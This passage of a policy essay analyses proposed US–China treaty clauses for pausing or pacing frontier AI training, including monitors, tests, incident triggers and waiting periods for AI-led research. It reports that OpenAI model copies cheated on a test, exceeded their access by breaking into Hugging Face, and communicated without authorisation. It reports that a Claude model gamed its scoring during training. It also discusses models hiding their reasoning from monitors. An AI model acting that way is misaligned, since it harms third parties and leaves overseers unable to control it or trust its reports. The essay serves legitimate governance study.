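Most copies of OpenAI's models had found the right answers to their test by cheating, but they concluded from published material that the scoring software would also check their method. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the software did not contain.

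Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a useful source of evidence besides test scores. Other AI systems can read this text and raise an alarm. OpenAI says that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it improved them with that incident in mind, so they may do worse on a different kind of failure. The written reasoning could also become less reliable as evidence. Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised this reasoning, which it tries to avoid because doing so might teach a model to hide what it is really doing.

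Monitoring during training has worked at least once. In February 2026 Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview learning to get high scores from its scoring software instead of completing tasks, and discarded three days of training. By spring, though, its engineers were producing training tasks faster than they could vet them. They froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

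### A model that could defeat the launch ban from outside

The intrusion clause is the one most closely related to nuclear weapons. If a model can send false orders through a command network, or persuade a president that missiles are on their way, people no longer effectively control the launch decision, even if they keep the formal authority to make it.

Nobody will let a foreign model practise on a real nuclear command network, so testers would need a substitute. One option is well-defended civilian software, which is already used to test models' hacking ability. OpenAI rates a model as critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. The model Astra scored 100 per cent on one established test. Because Astra might have seen the test material in training, OpenAI then built a harder test from 20 recently published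 flaws, and Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported. If the parties used such software as their substitute, the condition for halting would already be met. They could instead use replicas of their own command networks, but the other parties could learn from these where to attack.

Deception has no comparable test. Testers could run exercises in which a model tries to mislead retired officials, but the result would depend on who took part and how tired or frightened they were. Neither government could be sure that the result would hold in a real crisis.

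Both armed forces also want the underlying abilities. Lonergan lists intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting, and command and control among AI's potential military advantages. A model that helps with these has to predict how an opponent's officers will interpret a situation, and that is most of what it would need to mislead them. Hacking skill is at least as attractive because a country can use it to find weaknesses in its own networks as well as its rival's.

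The American government's treatment of Claude Mythos 5 supports the same conclusion. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that Washington was still restricting the model to approved American users, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to an earlier version. Washington wanted to have the capability while keeping it out of the wrong hands. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), an American policy group, finds little sign in China's published military doctrine that anyone in the armed forces favours restraint.

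Each government would prefer to have such models while the other did not. Under the intrusion clause, each would therefore be tempted to train them anyway and control who may use them. OpenAI did this with Astra, giving its most advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers. The two governments could also promise not to direct AI at each other's nuclear command systems. That promise would protect the launch ban and might be acceptable to both, but it would be another ban on use.

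### Proof before training

Under the evasion and intrusion clauses, training continues unless someone finds evidence of danger, so uncertainty favours the developer. The proof clause instead requires a developer to wait if it cannot tell whether its next model will be controllable.

American and Chinese definitions of control give the reversal some support. Experts from the two countries have met since 2019 under the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and each side has written a glossary of AI terms. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), control requires being able to test and evaluate something clearly and adjust the process accordingly. By that standard, a developer that cannot evaluate a model does not control it, even if the model has never misbehaved. The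 American glossary, Brookings (2024), defines controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making and output. A strict reading would disqualify every frontier model, because nobody fully understands how these models reach their decisions.

OpenAI already applies the same reversal on a small scale. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also held its largest run while it gathered evidence from smaller experiments about how the models behaved. But OpenAI itself wrote the requirements for restarting that run and judged that it had met them.

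A treaty would need a standard of evidence that two rivals accept, and that standard could be hard to meet. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each test and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so *n* tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence.

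| Tests without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible | Failures that this would mean in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A frontier model may attempt millions of tasks, and a single failure could be serious, so the requirement in the bottom row is not excessive. Even three million clean tests would be weak evidence if the model could distinguish them from real tasks. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, because in OpenAI's incident, copies that found a way past a barrier passed it on to others, and failures spread. Testing one copy at a time would have missed this.

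The proof would also have to concern a model that does not exist yet. Results from smaller models are the obvious evidence, but a larger model may have abilities that the smaller ones lacked. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. If so, a strict standard, honestly applied, would stop all frontier training for years. The proof clause would then amount to the fixed ceiling on compute that Scher and colleagues want, whereas a lenient standard would make the clause a formality.

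Governments would disagree most over who decides whether the proof is sufficient. A developer's own government would have an incentive to accept weak evidence. A rival government could veto every new model if it decided, and a neutral body would have to examine both countries' most valuable software. Still, the proof clause is the only one of the three that can stop training before a dangerous model exists.

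### An incident or a test score

Negotiators could avoid many of these problems by using an actual incident as the trigger. A clause might require a developer to halt training whenever one of its models breaks into an outside system. Nobody would have to choose a percentage or argue about whether a test was realistic, and the victim could provide evidence of the break-in. For example, Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security team received its first alert about the activity.

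The July record also shows how late such a trigger would act. The first unauthorised message between copies of OpenAI's model dates from 12 May. A team inside the company noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. The alert came 68 days after the first message. Anthropic found its April incident only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A duty to halt within 48 hours does little if the 48 hours begin about ten weeks after the incident. Finke rated the absence of serious incidents as an easy condition to verify, and these delays count against that rating.

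An incident trigger would also reward developers for monitoring poorly, since the company with the weakest monitoring would report the fewest incidents. A government that feared falling behind might prefer that. Chance also affects whether an incident occurs. Anthropic's three incidents depended on a contractor's mistake, and the same models would have caused none behind a working barrier. Astra, which reached OpenAI's critical level, was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

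A test score is available earlier, and inspectors can reproduce it. But tests become less useful as models improve, and developers can train models for them. OpenAI's critical threshold was a test-based trigger, and it delayed Astra by only a few weeks.

A rule could use both, with an incident starting a halt and tests ending it. Incidents are good grounds for starting a halt because they are hard to dispute once known, but their absence is a poor reason to end one, since a month without incidents proves almost nothing while the systems are paused. Under such a rule OpenAI would have stopped in July much as it did, but someone else would have decided whether the run could restart on 28 August. Outside scrutiny has some precedent. Two American research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic plans a similar review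 with METR. China would probably want to choose its own investigators.

### Whose control

All three clauses depend on Washington and Beijing meaning the same thing by control, which SCSP doubts. In its article, SCSP responds to Xi's call for human control of AI by asking, "whose control?" American safety debates mostly concern whether a model could escape oversight. SCSP argues that Chinese authorities worry more about whether the spread of AI will weaken the Communist Party's command of information and social order.

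SCSP's main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, which included fabricated recordings of leaders that could set off unrest. He recommended stronger Party leadership and tighter data management rather than slower development. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easy for officials to discuss the two kinds of risk as one. According to SCSP, Chinese developers usually have more to fear from politically sensitive output than from any future capability threshold.

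The glossaries differ in a similar way. The American experts define loss of control as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese definition also covers any system that does not operate as people intended. One of its examples is terrorists using a model to learn how to make weapons, even though the model may be obeying its user perfectly. Under the Chinese definition, a chatbot that repeated forbidden political claims could count as out of control. A treaty that used the phrase without defining it would leave each government to report different events.

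Control has more than one meaning even within the Chinese glossary. The lawyer Li Qiang, who wrote it, suggests borrowing two tests from international law on armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it equips the group and helps to organise its operations, but it has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, OpenAI arguably kept overall control in July, because it organised the exercise and supplied the computers. It did not have effective control of the break-in, because nobody had ordered it.

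The best reply is that a treaty does not need a shared philosophy of control. The evasion clause refers to operators, and it applies equally whether they answer to a board of directors or a Party committee. Both glossaries cover a system that its operators cannot oversee. The Party also has its own reason to care, because a model that its operators cannot stop is not under the Party's control either. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Beijing probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing has an interest in rules that bind American laboratories.

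This answers the objection about meaning, but agreeing on a definition would not make either government willing to stop. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", SCSP reports, and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Proposals for joint testing

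To replace the word "control" with a list of tests, the two countries need to agree on the tests. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. It also cites a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that set two conditions for talks: the countries should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies equally.

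The think tank wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let the Chinese side ask questions. The two governments would then decide which threats from frontier AI were serious enough to require slowing down, starting with a narrow list. A working group would explore what joint testing could involve.

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has a more modest plan, close to that of MacCarthy and Schonander. The two countries would exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities in their own models, including the ability to evade an operator. MacCarthy and Schonander would also have them exchange methods for keeping models inside secure test environments. Sheehan warns that learning to test for an ability can come close to learning to build it. He would generally share a technique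 if it adds far more to safety than to capability, say 25 per cent against 2 per cent. If even that seems too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing without the technical details.

An exchange of this kind could supply the tests for an evasion clause, but neither government would see the other's results. In fully joint testing, each side might write half of the tests, run the whole set on its own models in front of the other's observers, and let them take away only the scores. The observers would still need some assurance that the developer had brought its strongest model. They would learn something about that model's abilities from the scores, which gives a government one reason to bring a weaker one.

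The September summit produced an incident channel and a date for further talks, both of which the Center for American Progress had asked for in some form. The two governments' published results included neither a definition of a genuine security threat nor a group to work on joint tests.

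## Limits on using AI to build more capable AI

Like the launch ban, a rule that no AI system may design, train or improve another without human approval restricts one use of a model and lets developers build and own any model they like. But the restricted use is making the next model, so the rule would act directly on training. It is the main exception to the argument that limiting what people authorise AI to do does not affect its capabilities.

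### How the rule would slow training

A large training run follows months of research. Someone has to think of changes to the model's design, write code for small experiments, interpret the results, choose the data and build the tasks the model will practise on. If AI models do much of this work and a rule bars them from it, the next training run starts later or produces a weaker model.

The same treaty limit could slow progress mildly in one year and halt it a few years later, because its effect depends on how much the models contribute. If AI makes a laboratory's research 1.7 times as fast as its staff could manage alone, taking the AI away cuts progress to about 59 per cent of its former speed. If AI makes the research five times as fast, only 20 per cent remains. If models do all the research and no people are left who could take over, progress stops until someone gives approval.

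### How much of the research AI already does

Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated and engineers approved 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic told the American securities regulator that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each of its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the average for 2024.

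Anthropic's models have not improved 45 times as fast. METR, the research organisation that also investigated OpenAI's July incident, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from this that AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, the figure used above. On that estimate, a complete ban on AI assistance would slow Anthropic's research by about two fifths.

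The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that the overall acceleration could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research.

Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The gap between this figure and the 90 per cent of code that Claude writes suggests that people still direct most projects.

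This could change soon. Assuming nobody deliberately slows down, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect that some time in 2027 a company would rather have its research done entirely by AI than by the best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's report, the one of them who expected this soonest gave even odds of it happening before 2029, so the forecast is sensitive to new evidence. If it is right, a rule banning AI from the research would by then remove the more valuable part of a laboratory's research workforce.

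### From the Beijing red lines to a waiting period

Western and Chinese scientists proposed a rule of this kind in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. IDAIS offered their statement as a means of international coordination. Its first red line is that a system must not "be able to" copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024). The red line also covers a system that creates new systems as capable as itself.

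"Approval and assistance" requires a person to take part in the work as well as sign off on it. The words "be able to" are harder to interpret. They could restrict a use, so that nobody may let a system improve itself alone, or a capability, so that developers would have to stop training before a model acquired the skill to improve itself alone. A later statement from the same series of dialogues, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, uses the stricter reading, describing the Beijing text as prohibiting the development of systems that can improve autonomously. It would also have developers demonstrate to their own governments that they will not cross such lines.

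The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement by the research organisation FAR.AI on its website. Enthusiasm is easy to express at a meeting, and neither government has adopted the proposed red line.

By July 2026 the idea had support inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,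 OpenAI, and Meta*), and the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reply reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make its successors more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

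Amodei chose a waiting period because AI assistance comes in many degrees. Companies have long used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data, and a ban on all such help would stop much harmless work. At the other extreme, models would build their successors without any human understanding of the process. A waiting period avoids the need to sort research tasks into permitted and forbidden ones, because it depends on which model does the work and how long ago its training finished.

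Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026)). Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### What a wait does to the pace

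Suppose each model takes 120 days to produce its successor. The laboratory then produces 365/120, or about 3.0, generations a year. If it has to wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, before putting each new model to work, a generation takes 195 days and the pace falls to 365/195, or about 1.9 a year.

This calculation assumes that every new model is different enough to require a wait, that all generations are equally large steps, and that research stops completely in the meantime. The last assumption is the least realistic. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If research during the wait runs at a share *r* of its full speed, a generation takes

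120 + (1 − *r*) × 75 days

| Speed of research during the wait (*r*) | Days per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 195 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 157.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 135 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 120 | 3.0 |

If the laboratory can use an older model that is 80 per cent as useful as the new one, the rule reduces the laboratory's pace by about a tenth instead of more than a third. The wait would matter more if automation shortened the time between models. A laboratory that produced a new model every 30 days would have two or three models waiting at any time, so the one it could use would be further behind the newest.

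Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they support each other less than they seem to.

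Lifland also compares Anthropic's two voluntary steps. He estimates that a 14-day wait after every new model would delay full automation by about two weeks, while the six-week delay to pretraining holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly low. The comparison favors the wait because Lifland's model repeats it for every generation but includes the pretraining delay only once. Still, it makes sense that postponing one training run achieves little if human and AI researchers keep working on the next one.

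### Accusations of self-interest

Some critics think the proposal does far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing to 85 km/h. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

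Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the plan, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic is accused of this because it supports regulation. In response to the essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Amodei aimed to consolidate control over AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026).

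The accusation is plausible for parts of the November plan. A large company can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small one, and Anthropic has already begun to admit evaluators. The plan covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so whether the waiting period would protect the leaders depends on what those capabilities are compared with. If they must be greater than any existing model's, only the leader has to wait and its rivals can catch up. If they must be greater than those of the developer's own last model, everyone waits and the order stays roughly the same.

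Amodei also wants federal law to let states pass stricter rules and to keep companies liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz, who criticizes Anthropic on other points, agrees with both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company that mainly wanted protection from regulators and courts would be unlikely to ask for either. The rule could also work even if its author stood to gain from it.

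Chinese officials and state media responded to the September essay before Amodei proposed a waiting period. The essay called for cooperation with China on pacing, but also for continued restrictions on chip sales, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that all parties should work together and that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). An editorial quoted in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) attributed it to fear of competition.

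These complaints are about chip controls and Amodei's motives, and would apply much less to a rule that bound laboratories in both countries equally. Taken literally, Xi's own call to keep "the development of AI" under human control is a call for something like that rule. But an American law that slowed only American companies would not need Chinese consent, and a joint rule would have to gain acceptance despite its association with the chip controls.

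### How it differs from the launch ban

Both rules require a human decision before a grave step. The similarity ends there.

| | Launch ban | Human approval for AI-led AI research |
|---|---|---|
| How often someone must decide | Perhaps never | At least once for every new model |
| Cost of complying | Almost nothing for a government that wants to keep the decision | Slower progress, and possibly a lost lead |
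| Visibility | Hidden in nuclear command systems | Hidden in companies, but with logs, chip records and many witnesses |
| Effect on training | None | Slows it, and can stop it if people refuse approval and AI does nearly all the work |

Whether states would agree to require approval for AI-led research depends mostly on what they would have to give up. By the measure that Downs and colleagues use, the requirement is a deep commitment, because a government would have to give up something it wants every day. When AI contributes little to research, companies can easily do without it and the rule barely affects training. When AI contributes most of the research, the rule could hold training back a great deal, but companies would give up more by complying and a country that cheated would gain far more. The rule is therefore a poor candidate for a quick agreement like the one in Lima.

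### Approval, secrecy and human researchers

Approval of each step in AI development could easily become a formality. Managers who approve the next experiment usually want it to go ahead, whereas people who approve a nuclear launch have every reason to hesitate. There may also be too much code to review. If an engineer produced 100 lines a day in 2024 and an AI now produces 4,500 a day in the engineer's name, reading them at five seconds a line takes more than six hours. A useful rule would therefore have to require approval for each model rather than each step, from someone outside the project.

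A fixed wait is more robust because nobody can waive it in a hurry, but somebody still has to decide whether a new model is capable enough to need one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that judges its own models has an interest in setting the threshold a little higher.

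Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that negotiators might borrow. It applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as evidence that the company has already met it. However, the range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends both below and above two, so a government that wanted to avoid a halt could cite a respectable analysis in its favor.

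Outsiders also struggle to see how a company uses its own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges this and proposes that companies publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their compute. METR had far better access than any foreign inspector could expect, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, so an American company would be very unlikely to show it to a Chinese inspector.

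Counting chips helps less here than it would with a ceiling on compute. An AI system that does research is a finished model answering requests, so its chip use looks much like that of a model serving customers. An inspector who could tell training from other work would still classify this research as other work. Logs of what each agent did would show the difference, but they contain the research that the company wants to protect, and policing research is already the hardest part of a compute treaty. Whistleblowers may be more useful, because hundreds of employees would notice if a model that was not yet supposed to be in use had been put to work.

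The rule would still allow training led by people, which is its most serious weakness if the aim is a halt. A company could still use more chips, hire more researchers or train a much larger model by familiar methods. By METR's tentative figures, Anthropic would keep about three fifths of its present speed without AI assistance, so it might still produce a dangerous model, only later. A country with many skilled researchers but weaker models would lose less from the rule than its rival. To restrict human-led training too, the parties would need to add a limit on compute or capability and verify compliance with it.

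### When use becomes training

Rules about use are easy to separate from rules about training when a developer trains a model first and uses it afterward. But in AI-led research, a company uses its newest model to develop the next one, so it is deploying one model and developing another at the same time. Most of this happens before any public release, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not cover it.

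When a model learns from live tasks, its training becomes harder to separate from its use. A developer can record what the model does for customers, score the results and adjust the model to make successful behaviour more likely. In 2025 the software company Cursor said it did this with the model behind its code suggestions, releasing a version, collecting data on which suggestions programmers accepted, and training the next version within hours. That model was narrow and far smaller than a frontier model. If frontier developers updated their models in the same way, training would have no clear end, and each customer's task would also be a small part of training.

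A waiting period would need a different starting point for a model that learns every night. Anthropic's version runs for 14 days "after training" a model that advances the frontier. If nightly learning counts as continued training, the wait never begins, and if each update counts as a new model, the wait restarts every day and never ends. Many small updates could also add up to a large gain without any one looking significant. Regulators could require developers to freeze and test a version at fixed intervals, and allow only an approved version to do research. A compute limit would have to count all the computation that had gone into a model, not just the latest run.

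A rule about how people use AI can restrict training if it limits the use of AI to build more capable AI. The argument about the launch ban still holds, because deciding whether to use nuclear weapons is not a step in building the next model. Forbidding machines to make that decision therefore doesn't restrict how developers train their models.

Continuous learning would cause problems in nuclear command. A warning system that adjusted itself after every alarm would no longer be the system that officers had tested. Under the hypothetical standard that treats each retrained version as new, every change would require another year of exercises. Armed forces could avoid this by freezing the version used in nuclear command.
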